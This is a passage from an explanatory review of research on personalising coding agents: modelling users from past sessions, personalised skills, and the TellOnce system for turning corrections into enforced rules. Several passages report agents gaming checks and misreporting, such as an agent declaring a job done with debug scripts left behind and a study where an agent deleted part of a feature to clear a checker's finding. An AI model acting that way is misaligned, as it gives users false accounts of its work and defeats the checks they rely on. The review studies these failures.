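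All of these models date from 2025. Newer ones may ask better questions without help, which would leave the ToM agent less to add. They may also write more accurate profiles. Researchers have kept developing benchmarks in which the agent has to discover what the user wants. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, June 2026) introduced one that reveals the requirements gradually over a coding session.

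### Three weeks with working developers

Zhou and colleagues also gave the system to 17 software developers who already used OpenHands from the command line. The developers worked on their own everyday tasks for three weeks, over 209 sessions. The coding agent could consult the ToM agent whenever it judged this useful, and the developers could ask for a suggestion themselves. The ToM agent made 174 suggestions, fewer than one per session.

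Developers could accept each suggestion, modify it, or reject it and continue with the original instruction. They accepted 74.1% unchanged and another 12.1% with changes, which together make up the 86% described as useful in the abstract. One suggestion cited as valuable was "keep your code edit minimal", which is what the programmer with the oversized bug fix wanted her agent to remember. One participant said that the ToM agent helped to spell out rules that were already in past conversations.

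Whether developers accepted the ToM agent's suggestions depended on how much information it had. In a close review of 50 randomly chosen suggestions, the agent did well when a request was somewhat vague but had enough technical context. It did much worse when a developer asked for a suggestion without saying what the task was. Successful suggestions typically had confidence scores of 90–95%, while failed ones often had scores around 70%. If this pattern holds in a larger sample, a product could have the agent ask the developer whenever the score is low.

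The study had no control group, so it measured how often developers accepted suggestions, not whether they worked faster or produced better code. Many developers would accept a suggestion to add tests from any competent colleague, even one who knew nothing about their preferences. The participants already used OpenHands and may have been more willing than most to try a new feature.

In the field study, each suggestion from the ToM agent went first to the developer, who could stop a wrong one before it affected the code, whereas in the benchmark the advice went straight to the coding agent. The study's acceptance rate suggests that about one suggestion in seven would have gone against the developer's wishes if the system had acted on it automatically.

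### Satisfied users and failed tasks

In the benchmark, the simulated developer's ratings didn't always match the test results. Zhou and colleagues counted a score of 3.5 or more as high satisfaction. With Claude Sonnet 4, the simulated developer was highly satisfied in 21.5% of the failed tasks when the agent had a user model, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. The share also rose for the other two models, from 3.7% to 19.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 5.9% to 15.4% for Qwen3.

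The paper's interpretation is that the simulated developer rewarded good process. In one example, it praised an agent for asking for all the key details up front, which matched the preference in its profile. In another, it gave credit for meaningful progress. Real developers might reasonably do the same, since a partial fix from an agent that communicates well can save them time. But in the second example, the simulated developer praised the fix itself, calling a change to the plotting library Matplotlib a "precise fix with minimal back-and-forth" even though it didn't resolve the issue.

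User satisfaction can be a misleading way to judge a user model. An agent that has learned a developer's style can produce a small change with a short summary and the kind of commit message she likes, and still leave the bug in place. Because the result looks like her own work, she may check it less carefully. This can happen even when the agent isn't sycophantic and has tried its best to fix the bug.

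Even so, a high satisfaction rating may have been a more reliable sign of success with the user model, because the agent failed far fewer tasks. If the percentages above are shares of failed tasks, as the paper defines them, then out of 500 tasks the developer would be highly satisfied with about 43 failures and 291 successes with the user model, compared with 36 failures and 87 successes without it. Failed tasks would therefore account for 13% of the highly satisfied ratings with the user model and 29% without it. The danger is concentrated in the tasks that the agent gets wrong, where the simulated developer was more than twice as likely to be satisfied when the agent had the user model.

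The simulated developer also gave low satisfaction scores to some agents that passed the tests, because they ignored its preferred typing style or left out a brief summary. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3, this happened most often when the coding agent searched the history itself, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had the fewest such cases in that setup. The paper suggests that modelling a user's preferences badly can leave her less satisfied even when the task succeeds.

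It is unclear how closely these ratings resemble those of real developers. A manual check of 30 ratings found a strong correlation with human judgement (*r* = 0.86), but the reviewers were assessing someone else's session. The simulator may also have had more information than a developer would. One sample rating says the problem "remains unresolved per the evaluation", which suggests that the simulator had seen the test results. A developer without those results could be even easier to satisfy with a failed fix.

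Studies that compare language models with real users don't agree on which way the models err. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators as users of the same customer-service agent. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and supplied more information at once, and the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose ones. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined most closely, also rated the quality of the interaction more generously than people did. GPT-5, which plays the developer in ToM-SWE's tests, scored 72.4 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The researchers caution that their findings may not extend to coding. In some profiles, ToM-SWE's simulator also had instructions to be difficult, which might offset part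 of the usual cooperativeness.

In coding, the bias may be in the opposite direction. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from OpenHands users and asked three language models to predict them from the full sessions. The models tended to predict lower ratings than the users gave, and their predictions correlated only weakly with the real ratings (0.14 to 0.23). The models had no profile of the user, so ToM-SWE's simulator might do better. Still, no simple correction would turn its scores into those of real developers.

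The same study shows that satisfaction and measured performance can diverge among real users too. Chen and colleagues compared versions of OpenHands that ran on different models, across more than 36,000 sessions. GPT-5 outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding-related benchmarks, yet users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher overall and in four of the seven corresponding kinds of task. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, and the users who gave ratings tended to write more messages than the rest. Higher ratings correlated only weakly, at about 0.1, with committing code and pushing it to a shared repository, so a developer's rating of a session reveals little about whether she kept the code.

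## Whether the gain comes from knowing this particular user

An agent that reads a user's past sessions may do better for two reasons. It may learn something about her, such as what she means by a word she uses loosely. It may also learn something that would help with anyone's request, such as the kind of detail people tend to leave out. ToM-SWE's tests can't separate these explanations, because the agent never received another developer's history.

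Suppose the programmer's agent makes smaller changes after reading five of her old sessions. Small changes are good practice in most projects, so five sessions from a stranger might have had the same effect. Comparing her history with no history doesn't help, because both explanations predict an improvement. The test has to keep the amount and format of the history the same and change only whose it is. If S is the agent's score in each condition, the gain splits into two parts:

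S(own) − S(none) = [S(other) − S(none)] + [S(own) − S(other)]

The gain from giving an agent a user's history has two parts. The first is the gain that another person's history would also provide, and the second is the extra gain from the history being the user's own. If the first part accounts for nearly all of the gain, a company could give every user the same good examples and store nothing about any of them.

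### Requests that are ambiguous in a personal way

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, ran this comparison on ambiguous requests whose intended meaning depends on the user. Someone who asks an assistant to "normalize" data might want the values rescaled to a fixed range or expressed as distances from the average. An assistant that has seen her choose the second meaning several times shouldn't need to ask again.

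Their benchmark, CAPA, contains 600 synthetic sessions. The tasks come from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises with tests. A language model rewrote the exercises as the requests of simulated users, using six kinds of recurring ambiguity. A user may:

- rename programming concepts in the vocabulary of her own field;
- blur conditions and thresholds, for example by writing "the small ones";
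- leave out conventions that she takes for granted, such as "our format";
- assume that the assistant can see her files or server;
- write "it" or "the function above" when several things would fit;
- describe only the normal case and expect the assistant to handle errors.

Each of the 60 simulated users has two of these habits and a personality, such as an impatient scripter or a wary security auditor. The model under test reads the full text of five of a user's ten sessions and then attempts the other five. Xu and colleagues measured eventual success (solving the task within the eight turns allowed) and first-turn success (solving it in the first reply without asking anything).

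Averaged over 12 models, access to the user's history raised eventual success by 6.8 percentage points and first-turn success by 15.6 points, so the benefit was mainly that the simulated users had fewer questions to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best first-turn result, going from 24.3% without history to 60.3% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved slightly fewer tasks overall with history than without it (78.7% against 79.0%), but far more in its first reply.

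For three of the models, Xu and colleagues also replaced the five sessions with five from other users. The table shows first-turn success, with the last column calculated from the other three.

| Model | No history | Other users' history | User's own history | Share of the gain from other users' history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 93% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% | 57% |
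| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 gained 28.7 points with the user's own history and 26.7 with strangers' histories. DeepSeek V4 Pro's percentage means little because its whole gain was seven sessions out of 300. If the conditions were independent samples, the standard error of the difference between the gains from the two kinds of history would be 3 to 4 points. The 2-point differences for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could therefore be chance, but GLM-5.2's 12-point difference probably isn't.

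Having the user's own history made almost no difference to eventual success. GPT-5.5 did slightly better with other users' histories (85.0% against 84.3%), and the other two models did better with the user's own by 0.7 and 1.3 points.

GPT-5.5's results may depend more on when it asks questions than on what it knows about the user. Given the original exercises in full, it solved 89% on the first attempt. Given the ambiguous versions without history, it solved 2.3% in its first reply and 74.3% eventually, so it probably began most sessions with a question. Seeing any five completed sessions, even another user's, might have encouraged it to submit code sooner.

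The control also gives strangers' histories an advantage. Each user has two of six habits, so about three in five of the other users share at least one habit with the user they replace. If Xu and colleagues drew the sessions at random, nearly every replacement history contained at least one session from such a user. Part of the 93% could then come from learning a shared habit. Excluding users with overlapping habits would give a better estimate of what only the user's own history can supply.

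### Raw sessions, memory systems and a gate

In these tests, the models read complete transcripts. Products usually store short notes instead, so Xu and colleagues also tried two general memory systems on the user's own sessions. One, mem0, extracts and updates facts, while the other, A-mem, organises memories into linked notes. With mem0, GLM-5.2's first-turn success fell to 18.7%, the same as with no history. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with either system than with no history. GPT-5.5 lost little with A-mem, scoring 29.3%, but dropped to 11.7% with mem0.

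Xu and colleagues suggest that these systems store the wrong kind of information. To learn what "our format" means, a model needs the vague request, the misunderstanding and the correction together. A system that looks for separate facts may keep the topic of the session but lose how these three are connected. Neither system makes the model decide whether it has enough evidence to start coding. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

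Other studies also found weaknesses in memory systems. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on real repository histories, reports that agents needed far fewer steps with the raw record of earlier work than with a memory system. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests how well personal agents learn how a user wants to be helped, memory systems that retrieve stored passages did no better than no memory. However, raw transcripts become impractical as they accumulate, because a year of work does not fit into a context as easily as five short exercises do.

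Xu and colleagues' own method keeps the transcripts and adds a gate. Before the assistant replies, a separate call to a language model checks the past sessions for consistent evidence of how this user resolves the ambiguity. If it finds enough, it points the assistant to the most informative session. Otherwise, it describes what remains unclear so the assistant can ask about it. The gate raised first-turn success from 31.0% to 44.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 46.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5.2, while eventual success stayed within one point. It barely changed the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

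The gate was tested only with the user's own history, so the results don't show whether its extra gain depends on whose history it receives. For GPT-5.5, the gate added 13.3 points, far more than the 2-point difference between using the user's own history and using strangers' histories. The gate may simply have made the model more willing to answer. A good gate also has to detect when the history doesn't answer a question, and *iPrefBench* (2026) suggests that this is hard. In its tests of agents that operate mobile phones, more history led to fewer unnecessary questions but didn't help the agents recognise what was still unresolved.

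### Skills drawn from real developers' sessions

CAPA's simulated users always have a habit to learn, because CAPA's designers gave them one. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) used real developers, whose habits may be weaker and appear less often. It started with 8,866 public sessions with command-line coding agents from the SWE-chat collection. Most were unusable because the researchers couldn't reconstruct the code or its dependencies, or because the agent had made no substantial edits. That left 206 sessions from 13 developers.

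Huang and colleagues used about 80% of each developer's sessions to write a skill and kept the rest for testing, which gave them 42 test tasks. They did this with five random splits, for 210 replays in each condition. Because they split the sessions without regard to order, the study doesn't measure how well a skill works when preferences change over time.

A program first drafted each skill by matching patterns in the developer's messages that indicated her tone, how she likes to work and how she corrects the agent. A language model then compared the draft with the sessions, removed unsupported rules and added ones that the program had missed. To avoid mistaking a one-off instruction for a preference, it was instructed to keep a rule only if at least two of the developer's messages, from different sessions, supported it. It also had to leave out file names, tools and anything else specific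 to a task, so that the skill would describe only how the developer works.

For each test, the agent started with the code as it was before the original session and received the developer's real first message. A user simulator was given a summary of everything the developer later requested, and it followed up if the agent missed something. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the result out of 100. In the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol at its low setting both refined the skills and wrote the code.

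| Skill given to the agent | Average score | Replays with at least one follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.27 | 24.8% |
| The developer's own | 67.64 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's | 67.75 | 27.6% |
| Pooled from all 13 developers | 68.38 | 30.0% |

Another developer's skill helped as much as the target developer's own, so the average gain doesn't depend on knowing the person. Only the pooled skill was significantly better than no skill (*p* = 0.003, against 0.084 for the developer's own), and it scored practically the same (68.37) when Huang and colleagues rebuilt it without the target developer's sessions. However, the three skills didn't differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that pooling is better than personalising.

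The skills seem to have helped by making the agent more thorough. It reported successfully validating its work in 43.1% of runs without a skill, 58.9% with the developer's own skill, 54.1% with another developer's and 57.4% with the pooled one. Most developers want an agent to check its work, so advice to do so transfers easily from one developer to another. The agent also edited more files with the developer's own skill, an average of 2.22 instead of 1.65, which a developer who wants small changes wouldn't like.

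None of the skills reduced follow-ups in this comparison. Huang and colleagues also tested eight pairings of a model that refined the skill with a model that wrote the code. The developer's own skill reduced follow-ups in four pairings and increased them in the other four. It raised the score in six, but only one of those gains was statistically significant. Even if the skills had no effect, eight independent tests would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result.

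The scores also varied for reasons unrelated to the skills. GPT-5.6 Sol at its high setting was tested without a skill in two sets of runs, one for comparison with each skill-writing model. It scored 68.59 in one set and 63.14 in the other. This gap is larger than the effect of personal skills in any of the eight combinations.

### How accurate the profile claims were

A personal skill might fail to help because its claims about the developer are wrong. To check for this, Huang and colleagues split ten skills into 95 claims and asked two doctoral students in computer science to compare each claim with the developer's sessions. They set aside four claims that at least one student considered generic or not about behaviour.

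| Judgement of the remaining 91 claims | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 80.2% | 62.6% |
| Weakly supported | 7.7% | 24.2% |
| Insufficient evidence | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Contradicted | 0% | 1.1% |

Each student found at least some support for about 87% of the claims, though the students often disagreed about whether it was strong or weak. About one claim in eight had too little evidence, despite the rule requiring two sessions. The average skill has 14 rules, so one or two of them might lack support in the developer's sessions. GPT-6 Astra refined the skills in this check, so the rates may differ for the GPT-5.6 Sol skills in the main comparison.

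Most claims were accurate, but the developer's own skill did no better than a stranger's. One reason may be that an accurate claim isn't necessarily distinctive. "She wants the agent to check its work" could be well supported for all 13 developers. Huang and colleagues found that 64.7% of the rules in personal skills were unique to one developer, but they judged this by wording, and two differently worded rules can mean the same thing. Even an accurate, distinctive rule may not affect the task at hand. For example, a rule about commit messages makes no difference when the developer hasn't asked for a commit.

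### When a developer has done similar work before

Personal skills looked more useful when the developer had done similar work before. For one of the five random splits, Huang and colleagues counted how many of the sessions used to write the skill were related to each test task. The table shows how many points the developer's own skill gained or lost against each alternative.

| Related past sessions | Against the pooled skill | Against another developer's skill | Against no skill | Test tasks |
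|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8.0 | +15.0 | −6.3 | 3 |
| 1 or 2 | −3.8 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 16 |
| 3 to 5 | −7.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 11 |
| 6 or more | +5.7 | +8.9 | +10.2 | 12 |

On tasks with at least six related sessions, the developer's own skill added about 10 points and beat every alternative. This is plausible, because a preference that appears in many similar sessions is easier to identify and more likely to matter in the next one. But the result comes from only 12 tasks, and results from such small groups can be unreliable. In the first row, which covers three tasks with no related sessions, the developer's own skill beat a stranger's by 15 points but did worse than no skill at all.

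The 12 tasks may also come from only a few developers, since only those with long records are likely to have six related sessions. The skill may have captured how to do that kind of work well, even though the model had instructions to leave out task details. Researchers could test this by giving the agent a skill from another developer who does the same kind of work.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that sorts news articles, rather than one that writes code. The model categorised each article with the help of a user's earlier articles, and was only 2.3 points more accurate than a model trained without any history. Replacing the user's history with a random stranger's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but most of that drop came from the wrong history making the model worse. Comparing the two histories therefore overstates the benefit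 of personalisation.

Replacing the user also changed the topics in the history. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the category labels of the past articles, the gap between the user's history and a random stranger's was still 86% as large. When they built artificial histories from other people's articles, matching the user's in category and similar in text, the real history's advantage shrank to 0.9 points. For users the model hadn't seen in training, the advantage over a similar person's history was 0.65 points, which could be due to chance.

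CAPA is less exposed to this problem because all its users' tasks come from the same set of exercises. Neither coding study found that a stranger's history lowered average performance. But *MemDev-Bench* found that unrelated history tended to make coding agents fail more tasks that they could otherwise solve, mostly because they reused what was in memory without checking whether it applied.

### Why the two coding studies differ

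CAPA found some benefit from knowing the user, at least for GLM-5.2, while Huang and colleagues found none on average. One reason is that the tasks differ. In CAPA, the request leaves out information that the code needs, and the user's past sessions show how she usually fills the gap. In the replays, the missing requirements were specific to each job, so a skill without task details couldn't supply them.

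The data also differ. Every CAPA session shows the same two habits, and the model reads all five transcripts. Each real developer's skill was written from about 13 sessions on average, and their preferences might appear in only a few. The agent then saw only a short summary of those preferences, and CAPA's tests of memory systems suggest that shortening a history can remove the useful part.

The studies also measured different things. An agent scores higher on CAPA's first-turn success when it doesn't have to ask, which is where knowing a user's habits should help most. Huang and colleagues measured how completely the agent did the job. On eventual success, the closest equivalent in CAPA, the user's own history was at most 1.3 points better than a stranger's, so the two studies nearly agree on that measure.

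Neither study measured whether the agent worked the way the user likes. Huang and colleagues instructed that personal style preferences be left out of the task summary, which both the user simulator and the grader relied on. An agent that exactly followed a developer's taste in commit messages would therefore earn little or no credit unless she had asked for that style in the session. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring this kind of benefit because it tests requirements that depend on the user's working conditions, such as getting authorisation before editing and keeping the user's existing changes separate.

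When a test does score personal requirements, the user's own record matters much more. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the multi-session coding test by Rakotonirina and colleagues, in which a simulated mentor sets conventions such as a prefix for function names. Four models scored 1 to 3 out of 100 without memory and 57 to 77 with the user's own preferences. Adding general experience from that user and from others raised the range only to 58 to 79, so the user's preferences accounted for most of the improvement.

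All four models scored lower when the system added other users' preferences than when it shared only general experience, even though it reserved seven of the ten results in each search for the user's own preferences. When Hu and colleagues removed that reservation, on average fewer than two of the ten retrieved preferences were the user's own, and scores fell. No model received only other users' preferences, so the test lacks a full other-user control. It also requires personal information by design, because no agent could guess an arbitrary prefix.

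Hu and colleagues' system keeps each user's preferences separate but shares reusable procedures among all users. Sharing helped most when the user had little relevant experience. In their web-navigation tests, it added 4.1 points when none of the user's past tasks involved the test task's website, and nothing when the user's history included a same-site example for nearly all the test tasks.

An agent could also use the comparison with other users to decide what to store about someone. *Less Is Personal* (2026) proposes a method for language models in general that values a past record by how much it helps because it comes from this user, separately from how much it improves the output overall. By that standard, "run the relevant tests" would usually belong in guidance for everyone. The programmer's wish for small changes would be worth storing under her name only if it led the agent to do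 something the shared guidance didn't already.

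## Remembering a preference and following it

Storing the programmer's preference for small changes helps her only if the agent then makes small changes. Suppose another developer tells his agent to clean up temporary files before finishing. In the next session, the harness loads the saved instruction, and the agent writes "clean up temporary files" as the last step of its plan. It then reports that the job is done, even though three debug scripts are still in the folder.

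A coding agent can have a user's preference available and still not follow it. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame, IBM and Tencent call this the access–compliance gap. They described it in June 2026 in *Getting Better at Working With You*, which they later revised and renamed *TellOnce*. In the failures they examined, some agents acknowledged a correction or repeated it in a plan and then didn't follow it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task.

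### Five ways to supply the same preferences

To measure the gap, the researchers collected 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases where they could match a correction to the behaviour that violated it. They turned 19 of these into test tasks, removed the preference from each prompt, and wrote 29 checks covering cleanup, workflow and style. The other 123 cases supplied the stored preferences. The table shows the average share of checks that six models satisfied.

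| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by mem0 | 42.5% |
| The full list of 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant preferences as scoped rules, checked during execution | 70.1% |

The agents satisfied nearly a third of the checks without any stored preferences, so memory isn't needed to explain that share. The failures with mem0, which also did poorly on CAPA, may include both cases where mem0 didn't retrieve the right memory and cases where the agent ignored a memory it had. The clearest measure of the gap between remembering a preference and following it comes from giving the agents the full list of rules. Retrieval couldn't be the problem because every rule was in the context, but the agents still failed 45% of the checks.

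Giving the agent only the relevant rules changed the result by one point, or about two of the 174 judgements in each condition, so the irrelevant rules apparently weren't distracting it. The last row uses the same preferences as the row above it but both changes their format and adds checks, so the 16-point gain can't be credited to checking alone. All the preferences came from one person, and another person's might be easier or harder to follow.

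Larger tests have found a similar gap for project rules. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, gave agents 500 coding tasks from 12 open-source projects and put each project's contribution rules in a local file. The agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs but followed only 64% to 67% of the applicable rules, depending on the harness. This was about nine percentage points higher than when they had to find the rules themselves. The file helped much more with some rules than with others. With one harness, OpenHands, it raised compliance with rules about git and commits from 63% to 90%, but compliance with rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, rose only from 21% to 31%.

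Coding agents can fail to follow even a trivial rule. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". In the main tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 60% to 68% of functions. Neither the length of the instruction file nor the position of the rule within it had a detectable effect. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function in a session, although McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis and it varied by task. If this pattern holds more widely, users may need to check near the end of a session that the agent is still following a preference loaded at the start.

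### One correction from start to finish

TellOnce, the system the revised paper is named after, turns corrections into rules and, where possible, into checks. The paper's example is a correction about workarounds, which are code that gets around a fault elsewhere. Suppose an agent tidies a file and deletes a comment explaining why the code retries a connection. The user replies, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed."

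A language model first reads this message on its own and decides whether it might contain a lasting correction. It would reject "Looks good", for example. In unclear cases it leans towards passing the message on, because later steps can still reject it.

A second call reads the recent conversation to work out what the user is rejecting and what she would still accept. She objects to losing the reason for the workaround but would accept new wording. The words "in this project" show that the request should outlast the task, whereas "for this refactor only" would not produce a stored rule. If the meaning or scope is still unclear after TellOnce rechecks the session, it doesn't save a rule.

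The system then records the rule with its scope and exceptions. The rule applies only to this project and only when an edit affects a workaround's explanation, and it allows equivalent wording. Next, TellOnce compares the new rule with existing ones. If an existing rule said to remove unnecessary comments, TellOnce could add an exception to it so that the two rules wouldn't conflict. Every change must be based on the user's own words, and TellOnce can remove an old requirement only if she explicitly retracts it.

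A component called the compiler then decides how to check the rule. An ordinary program can check only a few simple kinds of rule, such as a word limit, and only when they apply unconditionally. Judging whether a comment still explains a workaround requires a language model, so the compiler writes instructions for the model, stating when the check applies, what evidence it needs and what counts as a violation. Here, the model has to compare the edited file with the earlier explanation.

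Before using the check, the compiler writes three to nine examples in which an agent follows the rule, breaks it, or does something the rule doesn't cover. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers, and then the check runs on them. If the answers differ, the compiler can revise the check up to three times. TellOnce keeps a clear rule as written guidance if it has no working check, but deactivates an ambiguous rule.

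Weeks later, the agent opens a file with a comment explaining that the code retries once because an old proxy server closes idle connections. TellOnce selects the rule as relevant, shows it to the agent and records the comment. The agent saves a new version that keeps the retry but drops the reason. The check runs after the edit, identifies the missing explanation and prompts the agent to restore it. A shorter comment giving the same reason would pass. If TellOnce hadn't recorded the earlier comment, the result would be "unknown", which doesn't trigger a revision. TellOnce makes at most three revision requests per turn, then records any remaining violation.

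This describes the version used in the experiments. The plugin released for Claude Code is less strict. When a language model finds a violation, the plugin can only alert the agent in a later turn. Only simpler, programmed checks can stop the agent from finishing.

### Why current instructions take precedence

TellOnce reminds the agent that the user's current instructions and any required output format take precedence over learned rules. The current instructions are direct evidence of what the user wants now, while a learned rule is the system's interpretation of something the user said in the past, perhaps about different work.

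This order also lets her make an exception without changing her preference. If she usually wants short answers and says "be detailed this time", the agent should write a long answer now and return to short ones afterwards. If she says "from now on, be more detailed", the agent should change the stored rule. If learned rules came first, she would have to edit her user model before every unusual request, and a wrong rule could block the instruction meant to override it.

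The reminder is only text in the context, so an agent might not follow it. TellOnce partly guards against this by using the user's latest instruction when it selects rules, so it can leave out a rule that the instruction overrides. If it selects the wrong rule, the agent could receive a request to shorten an answer that the user had asked it to lengthen.

### Results on new tasks

The researchers tested TellOnce on two benchmarks, neither of which measures ordinary coding work. ClawArena tests agents with questions about a folder of files that changes over time, and sometimes checks files the agents produce. The tasks from MemoryArena involve planning group travel. Three simulated users with different preferences corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze each system's memory and gave the agents new tasks without corrections.

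The table shows task scores and the percentage of test questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable preference. PGMem, a memory system that links information about a user in a graph, followed preferences best of the alternatives.

| Benchmark and model | Violations: no memory | Violations: mem0 | Violations: PGMem | Violations: TellOnce | Task score: no memory | Task score: TellOnce |
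|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 | 53.4 |

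TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, while task scores stayed within two points of those without memory. Its three-point lead over PGMem with GPT-5.6 Sol on MemoryArena could easily be chance, since results varied by more than that between the three simulated users. Many violations remained, and Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke a preference on more than two-thirds of the ClawArena questions.

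Much of the improvement came from the rules, without any checks. On ClawArena, putting all of TellOnce's learned rules into the context reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's violations from 99.8% to 54.6%. Selecting only the relevant rules reduced them to 49.8%, and adding checks reduced them to 34.7%. Checking reduced violations by about 15 or 16 percentage points for each of the three models on ClawArena, close to its apparent effect in the coding diagnostic, but by less than three points on MemoryArena. A developer who doesn't want to install a checking system could therefore get a good part of the benefit from clearly written rules.

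The researchers did run one test on coding tasks, using the SWE-Together benchmark. The simulated user in this test had no personal profile and gave feedback on how to complete the work. TellOnce learned from 60 tasks, and the researchers scored the agent on 49 others, first on its initial answer and again after further conversation with the user.

| Model | First answer: no memory | First answer: TellOnce | Final answer: no memory | Final answer: TellOnce |
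|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.4 | 38.2 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | 38.6 | 62.8 | 68.2 |

The first answer better measures what the agent carried over from earlier tasks, and its score improved by less than two points. The learning and test tasks came from the same groups of repositories, so TellOnce may have learned more about the projects than about how to work with a person. It could also make up to two repairs before each answer, which might explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's larger gain in the final score. The results show that feedback can carry over to later coding tasks, but the direct evidence that TellOnce helps coding agents follow personal preferences still comes from the diagnostic built from one person's transcripts.

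### How far to trust the simulated users

Three profiles can't represent the range of preferences that developers have. The researchers tested their simulation method separately, on 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. The simulator issued a correction in 95% of the cases where the real person had, and issued none in 94% of the cases where the person hadn't. But its correction matched the person's actual preference only 67% of the time.

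The same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the simulated users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final answers. The scorer wasn't told which system had produced each answer, but if GPT-6 Luna misread a preference the same way when checking and scoring, TellOnce would still get credit for satisfying the misreading. The other systems used GPT-6 Luna to manage their memories, but it didn't check their answers. Scores from human judges or an unrelated model would show how much this matters.

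The experiments also didn't equalize how much computation the systems used, and TellOnce makes many extra model calls. It selects rules less reliably as they accumulate. In a separate test, it found 93% of the relevant rules when 47 were stored and 80% when there were 497.

### Preferences that resist checking

Some preferences can't be judged reliably from the evidence available while the agent is working. This was true of 19 of the 31 clearly specified rules the researchers gave the compiler, and it correctly declined to write checks for all 19. Eight of the remaining 12 rules, or about a quarter of the original 31, ended up with a check that passed all its tests.

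"Write elegant code" would be especially difficult. A language model could grade elegance, but it would probably enforce its own taste, or the average taste of its training data. The user could ask for something measurable instead, such as functions of no more than 40 lines. That might help, but a function's length doesn't determine whether it is elegant. TellOnce's compiler isn't allowed to replace a preference with a simpler one just to make it checkable, so this preference would remain written guidance at best.

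Other rules can be checked only if the harness records how the agent works. For example, running a linter (a program that looks for common mistakes) may leave no trace in the finished files, but it appears in a log of commands. Dang and colleagues found that about half of the rule violations in otherwise successful runs happened during the work and were not visible in the final result.

A check can also make an agent focus too much on passing it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted violations of project rules in 25 proposed code changes and gave agents the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker sold by her company. The findings raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's share of successful repairs from 46% to 90%. But when CodeAssure didn't check for deleted files, Sonnet removed the violation by deleting part of the new feature in 29 of 125 runs, compared with two when it did. A check for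 small changes could similarly lead an agent to leave out a necessary test, since that makes the change smaller.

An incomplete check can make the result worse than no check. In one of Wynter's cases, four calls to a function needed fixing, but CodeAssure reported only one. In four of five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed only that call. Without the checker, it fixed the whole problem every time.

### Enforcing a wrong rule

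Stricter enforcement makes an agent follow its stored rules more reliably, including the wrong ones. Validation doesn't prevent this, because it compares the check with the stored rule, not with what the user meant. If TellOnce derives the wrong rule from a user's correction, it can build a check that accurately enforces that wrong rule.

In a test with 120 instructions that should have become lasting rules, two model judges agreed that TellOnce preserved the meaning, scope and conditions of 105. It failed to save seven others and presumably saved about eight in a distorted form. None of the 72 instructions that were temporary or too vague became a rule.

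Turning a correctly written rule into a check can introduce errors too. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used language models to write test scripts for instructions from real projects' instruction files. The researchers examined 94 of the accepted scripts by hand and found that only 71.3% implemented the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If the instruction is to give tests descriptive names, with "test_login_fails" as an example, a script that makes this mistake might reject every other name, even descriptive ones.

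A simple calculation shows when enforcement is worth the risk. Let *q* be the probability that a rule is right, *c* the share of occasions on which the agent follows it, *b* the benefit of following a right rule and *h* the harm of following a wrong one. The average value of the rule on each occasion is:

*c* × [*q* × *b* − (1 − *q*) × *h*]

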